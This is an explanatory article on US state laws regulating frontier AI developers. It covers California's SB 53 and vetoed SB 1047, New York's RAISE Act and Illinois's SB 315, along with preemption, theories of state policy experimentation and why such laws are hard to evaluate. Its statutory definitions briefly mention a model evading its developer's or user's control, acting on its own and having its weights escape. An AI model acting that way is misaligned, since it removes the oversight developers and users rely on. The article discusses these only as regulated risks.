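# Do state AI safety laws teach governments how to oversee frontier models?

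## What are state frontier AI laws, and why are they called experiments?

State frontier AI laws are statutes that individual US states use to regulate the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. Broadly, the three laws require the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Congress has passed no comparable law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described New York and California as setting the de facto rules for the whole country while Congress struggled to agree on any.

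Supporters call these laws experiments. They argue that nobody yet knows how to regulate frontier AI well, so it helps if a few states try and other governments watch what happens.

### Which models and which risks

The definitions come from California's law, SB 53. AGORA, a public archive of AI legislation, has the full text under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, repeats the definitions almost word for word.

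Both laws start from the "foundation model": a model that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model consists of an enormous number of these steps, and their total is the model's training compute. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips, running without a break, would need just under four months. (The same letters also turn up as a speed rating for chips, in operations per second. The laws count the total, which is an odometer reading and not a speed.)

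The count includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by stopping the original training run early and doing the rest of the work afterward.

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but a company may learn that only after training. It can estimate compute beforehand, so the laws use compute as an imperfect stand-in for capability. *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025) recounts the criticism of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that used the same 10^26 figure together with a training cost above $100 million. Critics warned that a fixed number would in time catch routine models and miss smaller ones that reached worrying capabilities through more efficient training. SB 53 kept the number, but it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027,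 and every year after that, whether the legislature should change the definition.

Most of the heavier duties also depend on revenue. They apply only to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

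- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition expressly excludes some things, including lawful federal activity and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A collapse in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The words "single incident" exclude much more. If a chatbot harmed thousands of people in unconnected conversations, the total harm would not meet the definition, however large. Other governments' rules cover different harms. Laura Caroli's *Toward a Federal Framework*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a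 Washington think tank, compares nine frontier AI frameworks. It finds that the European Union's rules also cover large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm.

### How one state can regulate a company that sells nationwide

American states have a general power to legislate for public health, safety and welfare, and a company that does business in a state must obey that state's laws even if it is based elsewhere. The main constitutional limit on this power is the "dormant Commerce Clause". The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has inferred from this that states may not unduly restrict that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law.

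A 2023 Supreme Court case made clearer how much room that leaves. California had banned the sale of pork from animals kept in cruelly tight confinement, even if they were kept in other states. California imports most of its pork, so the cost fell mainly on farmers elsewhere, and they sued. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) reports that the Court let the law stand. All nine justices rejected the producers' proposed rule that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling business outside the state.

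The justices agreed on little else. Under an older test, a court may strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of those five also thought judges have no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections. Justice Gorsuch, writing for four justices on this point, observed that producers could change their whole operation, keep a separate line of compliant pork for California, or stop selling there.

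An AI developer has roughly the same options in principle, but leaving is expensive. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to Dougherty (2026) in Capitol News Illinois. A separate product line also makes no sense when the law requires a developer to publish a safety document on a website, since a document published for Californians is published for everyone. One large state can therefore set a rule that a developer follows nationally, without claiming any authority over the other 49.

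The pork case left open what happens when two states' requirements conflict. So far the frontier laws mostly differ without conflicting. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident and Illinois allows 72 hours, so a developer that meets the Illinois deadline also meets California's. As a precaution, New York limited its law to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York". MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such limit, and that the wording could help New York defend its law against a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause.

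### Preemption

Congress can override a state law by legislating against it. This is called preemption, and it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express from implied preemption. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. It is implied when courts infer the same result, either because federal rules fill a whole field, such as nuclear safety, or because the state rule conflicts with the federal one. For example, if a federal rule forbade developers to disclose something that Illinois required them to publish, the conflict would invalidate the Illinois requirement. Congress can also preempt more narrowly, displacing only state rules that are weaker than its own.

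Congress has not yet done any of this for frontier AI. In the summer of 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Several attempts have followed, including the bipartisan House draft covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). President Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. There is disagreement about whether the executive branch can go further on its own. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that, as of late November, the privacy group EPIC was arguing that it cannot.

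Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California and Illinois defend their own freedom to experiment, but SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from writing rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois has barred its local governments in a similar way.

### Timeline

- **September 2024:** California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, the first bill in the country aimed at extreme risks from frontier models.
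- **September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53, a lighter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener.
- **December 2025:** New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.
- **May 2026:** Colorado replaces its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect.
- **July 2026:** Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signs SB 315, with the country's first requirement for annual third-party audits.

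Colorado's act, unlike the others, never concerned frontier models. It was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems that help decide things such as whether people get a job, a loan or a home. It belongs in the comparison because Colorado's legislature passed a major AI law and then replaced it, so the state is an obvious place to look for evidence that lawmakers revise AI laws in light of experience. (New York also amended RAISE, in March 2026, but that followed from a deal between the governor and lawmakers over the original signing.) However, Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, so the state's experience was limited to debating the law and preparing for it.

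### The case for experiments and the case against

The idea that states are "laboratories of democracy" goes back nearly a century to Justice Louis Brandeis. Caroli applies it to frontier AI, arguing that states have tried a variety of approaches and that what they find "can—and should—inform federal approaches instead of being seen as an impediment." In its strongest form, the experimentalist argument is that any first attempt to regulate a new technology will contain mistakes, and that a mistake in one state's law does less harm and is easier to notice than one in a national statute. A later federal law can then copy the state provisions that worked.

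The claim has some support across political lines. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as a "test bed" that starts with transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank usually wary of regulation, writes that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

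The usual objection to state AI laws is that companies must spend effort reconciling many states' rules. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, raises a stronger objection that would apply even if only one state legislated. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025), he points out that a developer trains a frontier model once, over several months, and cannot train a different one for each state. A state that changes how developers train therefore changes the model for everybody, and people in other states live under a rule made by legislators they could not vote for or against. On this view, a state cannot confine its experiment to its own residents. Frazier would prefer that private companies run the experiments, in partnership with governments.

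His point about training is correct, but it applies less to the laws that passed than to the proposals he was considering. He wrote in August 2025, when the New York bill would still have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53, signed a month later, mostly requires documents and reports, which a developer can supply without changing how it trains its model. The point about voting is harder to answer. The best reply is probably that people in the other 49 states have representatives in Congress, which can preempt California whenever it chooses. Frazier's argument also creates a difficulty that he does not dwell on, because if one state's law changes a company's behavior everywhere, no unaffected state is left for comparison.

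Caroli's evidence is mostly about which bills can pass, which is narrower than the word "experiment" suggests. Her main finding is that the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes that requirement. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but lost it by the final text. A legislator in another state can learn a lot from this about what a governor will sign and what the industry will tolerate, but not about whether a shutdown switch would have prevented a disaster, since a good requirement can be vetoed as well as a bad one.

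Bills and vetoes are enough to learn which rules can pass, and the states have produced plenty of both since 2024. Learning which rules work requires a law in force and a record of whether incident reports arrive, whether developers test or guard their models differently, and what the law costs. There is much less of this evidence so far. SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026. RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. California's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing its yearly summary of safety incidents until January 2027, and the first Illinois report is due two years after that.

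## When does a state law teach anything to other governments?

The image of states as laboratories comes from Justice Brandeis's dissent in the US Supreme Court case *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). In 1925 Oklahoma had declared making and selling ice a public business and required a license for it, which the state could refuse if existing plants already met local demand. A licensed company sued Liebmann for selling ice in Oklahoma City without one. The majority sided with Liebmann and struck down the restriction. Brandeis conceded that the objections to this kind of economic planning were "obvious and grave", but he did not think the Court should stop Oklahoma from trying it. He saw it as a fortunate feature of the federal system that one brave state could "serve as a laboratory" for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

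The most famous experiment in American federalism was a weak one, and the Court ended it. Lawyers defending the law told the Court that conditions in the ice trade had noticeably improved since 1925, and they gave the act most of the credit. Liebmann's lawyers answered that the ice makers could have made the same improvements without it. Nobody had a comparison that could settle the point, and the market was changing quickly. Brandeis's footnotes put nationwide sales of household refrigerators at about 10,000 in all the years before 1920, and at 965,000 in 1931 alone. Other states acted without waiting for an answer. Arkansas passed a similar law in 1929, and legislators in five more states introduced bills.

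Brandeis did not explain how a second state would find out whether the first state's law had worked, or why the first state would take the trouble to experiment. Much of the later literature is about those two questions.

### Why a state might not bother

Suppose that a trial of a new law costs a state $10 million and yields information worth $50 million to the country as a whole. A state with 12% of the population, about California's share, would capture only about $6 million of that benefit, so it would decline to run the trial even though the country would gain $40 million overall. A state would need more than 20% of the population to come out ahead, and no state is that large. This is the free-rider problem, in which everyone wants the information but would prefer that somebody else pay for it.

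*Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman 1980) applies the idea to politicians seeking reelection. A governor who tries something new takes the blame if it fails, while governors elsewhere can copy it with little risk if it succeeds. *Laboratories of Democracy?* (Galle and Leahy 2009) reexamines whether decentralized governments innovate as much as the metaphor implies.

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) presents the most developed version, a model in which two districts each decide whether to run a trial. A trial costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and a successful trial raises the policy's value by 1. Once both districts have seen the results, each can keep its own policy or adopt the other's.

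If two identical districts each have *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.3, either would run the trial on its own, since it expects to gain 0.5 at a cost of 0.3. But if its neighbor is already running one, it can wait and copy, which gives it an expected 0.5 at no cost. Running a second trial would raise the chance of at least one success to 0.75, but the district would keep only 0.45 after subtracting the cost, so it waits. The second trial would still benefit the two districts together, raising their combined net gain from 0.7 to 0.9. In general, the second district waits whenever *k* is above *p*(1 − *p*), while the pair would benefit from its trial as long as *k* is below 2*p*(1 − *p*).

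Callander and Harstad also let the districts choose which policy to try, and the result gets worse. A district that expects its neighbor to copy picks a policy that suits the neighbor less, even at some cost to itself, so that the neighbor has to run trials of its own. (There is little sign of this in frontier AI. If California wanted a law that Illinois would find unattractive, it failed, since Illinois copied the definitions.)

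When states are alike, each can learn more from its neighbors' results, but each also has more reason to wait for those results instead of experimenting itself. In Callander and Harstad's model, free-riding weakens as districts become more different, because a neighbor's results are then less useful. *Decentralization and Policy Innovation* (Strumpf 2002) similarly finds that a central government experiments more than local ones do when a policy's payoffs are strongly correlated across places. But in the model in *Laboratories of Democracy*, a later paper in the American Economic Journal, decentralization produces more learning only if the districts are sufficiently alike. Frontier AI is close to the extreme case, since people in every state use the same few models from the same few companies. Whatever California learns about overseeing those companies is useful almost unchanged in Ohio,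 so Ohio has very little reason to run its own trial.

Three states have legislated anyway. The arithmetic above counts only the value of information, but legislatures normally pass laws for the benefits they expect at home. In the example, California would legislate if it expected more than 4 in direct benefits on top of the 6. Sponsors also get credit for a bill well before anyone knows its results, and national advocacy groups often write much of the text.

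However, a legislature that wants a law for its own sake can pass it without paying to find out whether it works, since most of what it would learn benefits other people. The free-rider problem may therefore reduce the effort states put into evaluating their laws more than it reduces the number of laws they pass.

The literature offers two remedies, both involving a central government. Callander and Harstad propose a "policy tournament". If states expect the national government to eventually impose one policy on all of them, each has a reason to run a good trial of a policy that others could accept, so that its own version is chosen. In an account of their work written for Stanford's business school, Andrews (2015) gives the example of Massachusetts, whose health insurance reform became a model for the Affordable Care Act. The incentive depends on Congress adopting the winner, so a federal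 statute that displaced the state laws and adopted none of them would remove it.

Dorf and Sabel (1998) propose the other remedy in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*. They would leave local governments broadly free to choose their own methods, but require them to share what they learn through regional and national bodies, which would use the pooled results to set and update performance standards. They saw this already emerging in areas such as nuclear plant safety and community policing. On this view, a decentralized system learns only if somebody makes its participants keep comparable records. Wiseman and Owen (2018) go further, pointing to rigorous policy experiments that federal agencies designed and largely ran themselves. No federal body currently requires California, New York and Illinois to collect comparable data about frontier developers.

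### Telling learning from copying

When one state passes a law and another later passes a similar one, the second may not have learned from the first. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) explain in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* that states facing the same problem at the same time can each reach the same answer from their own experience. To an outside observer, these independent choices look very much like a policy spreading from state to state.

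Even when one government did influence another, learning is only one possible reason. Gilardi (2010) lists competition and social emulation as the main alternatives. A legislature might copy a law to avoid losing business, or because respectable states now have one. Gilardi notes that researchers usually cannot tell from the evidence which of the three was the reason. He quotes Volden and colleagues, who concluded that after decades of study, systematic evidence of governments learning from one another "has been limited". He thinks this may be too pessimistic, but agrees that learning has been particularly hard to identify.

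Using a computer simulation of policymaking, Adam found that clusters of similar policies can mislead researchers into seeing diffusion where there was none. He suggests looking for policies that change while the politics stay the same, which partly avoids this problem. If a new party takes over and repeals a law, the election explains the repeal, but if the same governor and majority change their own law two years later, new information becomes a more plausible explanation, as do lobbying and a lawsuit.

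Michael Livermore, a law professor, raises a different worry in *The Perils of Experimentation* (2017). Most writers assume that experiments reveal how well policies work. Livermore points out that they also reveal political information, such as which arguments win, which voters care and what an industry can block. He notes that people can use this information for private advantage as easily as for the public good. A trade association that defeats a requirement in one state learns how to defeat it in the next. A decentralized system can therefore produce a lot of learning without getting better at making policy.

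### Five tests

From all this it is possible to say what would have to happen for a state's law to teach another government which rules work:

1. Real variation. States require different things of developers, or some states require nothing. Fifty copies of one law amount to a single trial.
2. Measured outcomes. Somebody records what happens, in terms that keep the same meaning from year to year and from company to company.
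3. A credible comparison. There is some way to estimate what would have happened without the law.
4. Transmission. Officials elsewhere receive the evidence, in a form they can use, before they make their own decisions.
5. Revision. Some government adopts, amends or drops a rule because of the evidence.

Oklahoma's ice law differed from other states' laws, and copies of it spread, but nobody agreed on how to measure success or compared results, so there were no findings about its effects to share. Learning which rules can pass requires only that states try different ones and pay a little attention to each other's news.

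The tests can also conflict with one another. Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* after he vetoed SB 1047. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules chosen partly because they produce information that later rules will need. They also wrote that states can pioneer new policies while working toward harmonization, to spare developers from having to comply with many different regimes. Both aims are sensible, but harmonization removes variation. A state that copies its neighbor's law to make compliance easier for developers gives up the chance to find out whether a different law would have worked better.

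### Why quiet years prove little

Frontier laws exist to prevent catastrophes, but catastrophes are rare, so a few years without one tell us almost nothing about whether a law works. Suppose that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year without a law, and that a good law halves it to 0.5%. The probability of three years without a catastrophe is 0.995³, or about 98.5%, if the law works, and 0.99³, or about 97.0%, if it does nothing. The ratio of these probabilities, about 1.015, measures how strongly three quiet years support the view that the law works. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the law worked would now put it at about 50.4%.

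Waiting longer does not help much. To reach a ratio of 10 to 1, which is still short of certainty, would take about 457 quiet years. A single catastrophe, on the other hand, would count 2 to 1 against the law, and it would take nearly 140 quiet years to cancel that out. (The catastrophe would also be a weak basis for condemning the law, since even a law that halves the risk leaves half of it.)

A dangerous model would be dangerous in every state at once, so three years across fifty states provide only three years of data. If each state ran its own separate 1% risk, the same period would yield 150 state-years and a ratio of about 2.

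Governments therefore have to learn from intermediate measures, events common enough to count and closely enough connected to the catastrophe to be worth counting. Suppose there were 20 serious near misses a year, and that a law halved them as well. The expected number over three years would fall from 60 to 30, and a count of 30 would favor "it works" by about 10,000 to 1. This evidence is good only if near misses are a real guide to the larger risk and companies report them as completely before the law as after it. Such consistent reporting is unlikely if the law is what makes companies report. Two earlier technology laws show how much the quality of the measure matters.

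### Data-breach notification

Laws that require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal data are among the best cases for the laboratory theory in technology law. Only California had one until 2005. Eight states followed that year, 19 in 2006 and 17 more by the end of 2009, which left five without. This gradual spread made the laws' effect easier to measure, because in each year some states had a law and others did not.

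In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) measured identity theft using victims' complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which collected them in the same way from every state, with or without a law. Counting breaches would have been misleading because the laws caused companies to begin disclosing them, so the recorded number would rise after a law passed even if the true number fell. The data covered 50 states over 16 half-year periods, for a total of 800 observations.

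A preprint by Romanosky and colleagues sets out the method. Slightly simplified, their equation is:

log(thefts in state *s* at time *t*) = β × (1 if the state has a law, otherwise 0) + controls + a constant for each state + a constant for each period

The state constants account for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona always having more identity theft than North Dakota, and the period constants account for nationwide changes. β then measures how much identity theft in a state changed, relative to the other states, after its law took effect. The estimated reduction is 5.7% in the preprint (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%) and 6.1% in the published article.

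The estimate would be wrong if states had passed laws because their identity theft was getting worse. Romanosky and colleagues looked for this and found no tendency for high-theft states to act earlier or faster. Chance seems to have played a large part in the laws' passage, which makes their effect easier to estimate. Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the California bill, attributed its passage to, among other things, "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

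The finding is not very robust. When the preprint uses thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm, the effect is significant only at the 10% level. It also appears about a year after a law takes effect, but not at six or eighteen months. A draft that Romanosky and colleagues presented in June 2008, before the later years of data existed, found no statistically significant effect, as quoted in iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* Comparisons between states were bound to be somewhat blurred, because the duty to notify depends on where the customer lives. An Oregon shop that lost Californians' data had to notify them whatever Oregon's law required, and a shop that improved its security for Californians also protected its other customers.

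The later paper *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* covers 2003 to 2018 and finds no decrease in the number or size of breaches, although Romanosky and colleagues distrusted breach counts as a measure. The laws are supposed to make companies invest in security for fear of losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) compares revenue at 302 stores of a large US retailer over the 20 weeks around the disclosure of a major breach, and finds no decline. If customers keep buying after a breach, the embarrassment of disclosing one gives companies little incentive to invest in security.

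The most useful result for other lawmakers came from studying the parts of the laws separately. Kesari (2022), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, found that just telling consumers had a small effect, while requiring companies to notify state regulators cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches seemed to backfire, raising reports of identity theft by 4%. Only variation between the states could have revealed these differences. They help legislators decide which clause to copy and which to leave out, as the laboratory theory predicts.

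Nearly all the copying had happened by then. Thirty-six states had adopted a law by the end of 2007, before even the 2008 draft existed, and Romanosky and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to measure the laws' effect. All 50 states had one by 2018. Breach notification therefore does well on variation, measured outcomes and comparison, but the laws spread years before the evidence appeared. Learning that such a law could pass was enough for states to adopt one. Once every state had a law, there were no states without one left for comparison.

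### Self-driving car disengagements

California's rules for testing self-driving cars are closer in form to the frontier AI laws. Since 2014, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test on public roads to report their "disengagements" every year. These are times when the software fails and hands back control, or when the safety driver has to take over to keep the car safe. The companies also report the miles they drove, so anyone can calculate miles per disengagement. The measure is appealing because disengagements are common while serious crashes are rare, and a car that disengages less often ought to be safer.

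Google's first report, which covered the period to November 2015, listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. The software detected a failure in 272 of them, and the driver took over for safety in the other 69. Google then replayed events in a simulator and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 cases if the driver had not stepped in. This was the most informative of these figures, but the rule did not require Google to report it.

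The numbers caused problems when people used them to rank companies. In the reports for 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked ahead of Waymo, Google's sister company, with about 18,000 miles per disengagement against about 13,000. But Baidu had driven less than a tenth as far and recorded only six disengagements. Apple's filings for 2018 show an average of about one mile between disengagements under its original way of counting. In the middle of that year, Apple switched to counting only "important" disengagements, and the average rose to about 2,000 miles. The change in counting presumably explains most of the increase.

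Waymo and Cruise both publicly dismissed the measure in early 2020. Their objections are sound, although both companies had an interest in making them. Each company decides for itself which takeovers were necessary for safety. A mile on an empty suburban road counts the same as a mile in downtown San Francisco. The reports omit testing in other states and cars in commercial service, which are the ones the public rides in. Worst of all, a company can improve its number by teaching its safety drivers to hesitate before taking the wheel, which makes testing more dangerous.

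The reports still gave outsiders some idea of which situations the software handled poorly, provided they were read one company at a time and with the written description of each event. They could not show whether California's rules made anyone safer, because the state had no figures from before the rules and no comparable figures from elsewhere. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the reports with ones on more specific kinds of system failure. That counts as revision in light of experience, though it took about a decade, and the state had learned more about its reporting method than about its safety rules.

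### Which precedent fits frontier AI

Frontier AI looks much more like the self-driving case. The breach studies could draw on hundreds of thousands of complaints a year, spread over 50 states. Only a handful of companies count as large frontier developers, and they are likely to report few critical incidents. If they reported a combined average of four a year, they would report two or fewer in about one year in four by chance, even with no change in safety, so a fall from four to two would be very weak evidence that safety had improved.

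The lack of an untreated group is harder to fix, because waiting will not help. In a separate study, Kesari (2022) evaluated California's 2016 breach standards with synthetic control, a technique that combines data from other states to match California's trend before the law changed. The estimated effect is the difference between California and that combination afterward. The technique requires comparison states that the law did not affect, and Frazier's point about nationwide models implies that SB 53 may leave none.

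Other comparisons are possible but weak. One could compare developers just above the $500 million revenue line with those just below it, but there may be only two or three on each side, and richer companies differ from poorer ones in many ways besides their legal duties. One could also compare the same company before and after a law, but models are changing so fast that almost any trend has several explanations. Even good results from one setting may not carry over to another. *What Work?*, which evaluates state cybersecurity rules, finds that regulation can meaningfully reduce breaches but that the effect does not generalize across contexts. It recommends that policymakers standardize breach reporting to improve later evaluations.

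That leaves documented cases, which are more modest evidence. For example, a developer might report an incident, the state might pass on a warning, and a second developer might then find and fix the same flaw. If someone recorded each step, the record would show that the reporting rule had an effect, even without a control group. Such cases cannot measure how much a law reduces the risk of catastrophe, but they can show whether a particular provision works. They also depend heavily on what information the state collects and whom it allows to see it. The disengagement reports suggest asking who decides what counts as an incident under SB 53's reporting rules, whether that definition stays fixed, and whether honest reporting makes a company look worse.

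## What was learned from SB 1047, the California bill that was vetoed?

SB 1047 would have required more of developers than any of the three frontier laws states have enacted since. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, both houses passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. No company had to comply with it, so any lessons come from its text, the debate over it, and what Newsom and Wiener did next.

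### What the bill would have required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were models trained using more than 10^26 operations, with computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost test would have kept the law from gradually covering ordinary companies as computing got cheaper. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, a new model of that size would fall outside the law. From 2027, a state agency would also have reset the operations figure every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

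There was a lower tier for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, took on a developer's duties for the result. (The drafting below that line was muddled. Read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a "derivative" of one, although other clauses told the original developer to plan for such changes.)

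The bill targeted "critical harm", a forerunner of "catastrophic risk" in the later laws. It covered the same kinds of weapons as those laws, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with little human oversight. Harm from weapons had to involve mass casualties, which the bill did not define, while cyberattacks and crimes by a model could qualify through either mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill also included other harms of comparable severity, which would have left courts some discretion over what qualified.

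Most of the duties began before training. The bill required the developer to secure the model against theft and write a safety and security protocol that named the tests for the model and the conditions for shutting it down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The public would have seen a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one.

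The bill would also have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping training and every copy of the model under their control. This would not have covered copies that other people had downloaded after a developer released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

SB 1047 would have required developers to test whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it in those ways. This clause was the most likely to keep a model off the market, and it depended on a judgment about risk that no standard test could settle.

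The bill would have required an outside auditor to check each developer's compliance every year from January 2026. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, but only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

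The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. When a customer rented enough capacity to train a covered model, the company would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it meant to train such a model, and be able to cut off its access. The rule covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second. Running nonstop at that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

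To hold a developer liable under SB 1047, the attorney general would have had to show that it had broken one of the bill's rules, for example by failing to take reasonable care. This is somewhat narrower than the description in Michigan Public (2024), which reported that the bill would have made companies legally liable for harms caused by their models. If the violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages and court orders. Companies could not have used contracts to pass the liability to their customers, and courts could have looked past a corporate structure that a company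 had unreasonably set up to avoid liability.

### What changed during 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions of SB 1047 between June 5 and August 22. The first drafts set no minimum training cost, and they covered models that performed as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, even if they were trained with fewer. Wiener added the $100 million minimum to reassure startups and the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning to reassure people who build on openly released models.

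*SB 1047 (Wiener)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, described a new state agency that would oversee the development of powerful models. The August amendments removed that agency but kept the smaller board. They also removed criminal penalties for false statements to the state and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Finally, they replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases.

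Several of these changes followed requests from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but still found parts of the text "concerning or ambiguous" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). OpenAI remained opposed. Wiener learned from the summer's negotiations which clauses particular companies objected to and what would satisfy them. Some objections were also good points about drafting, but nobody had tried either version of the bill in practice.

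### The arguments

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote into law what the large companies had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. A company can drop a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and a careful company may fall behind a careless one. Wiener also stressed that the bill's cost thresholds would exempt most startups, and that Congress had a poor record of regulating technology. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, supported the bill.

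SB 1047 faced broad opposition. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) describes staunch resistance from much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should set such rules. Representative Nancy Pelosi criticized the bill as a threat to innovation (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024). Opponents also warned that developers would stop releasing model weights if they might be held responsible for what strangers did with them.

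Much of the dispute was about whether a developer can know in advance what its model will make possible. If it can, a duty of reasonable care is an ordinary legal obligation, much like a carmaker's; otherwise, the developer would have to guess what a court might later call reasonable. Supporters could answer that a company unable to predict what its model will do has more reason for caution, but the company still wouldn't know how much caution the law requires.

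### The veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to regulating models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied the same strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

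Newsom rejected some of the other objections. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's point about smaller models was correct, but it is an odd reason for a veto, because leaving large models unregulated protects nobody from small ones. If small models are dangerous too, the remedy is to cover more models. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, attacked Newsom's point about use, arguing that the state must ensure developers build powerful systems safely because it cannot enforce rules on everyone who later uses them. That seems right for a model that could help someone build a weapon. It is less convincing for harms that depend heavily on the setting, such as a biased hiring decision, but SB 1047 was not about those.

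A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test for its heavier duties, so it depends on size at least as much as the bill he had vetoed. Either he had changed his mind about size, or his real concern was what SB 1047 demanded of large developers. A legislator in another state who took the veto message at face value would have dropped the compute threshold and perhaps kept the shutdown requirement. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that it would have been better to keep the threshold and drop the shutdown requirement.

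### From the veto to SB 53

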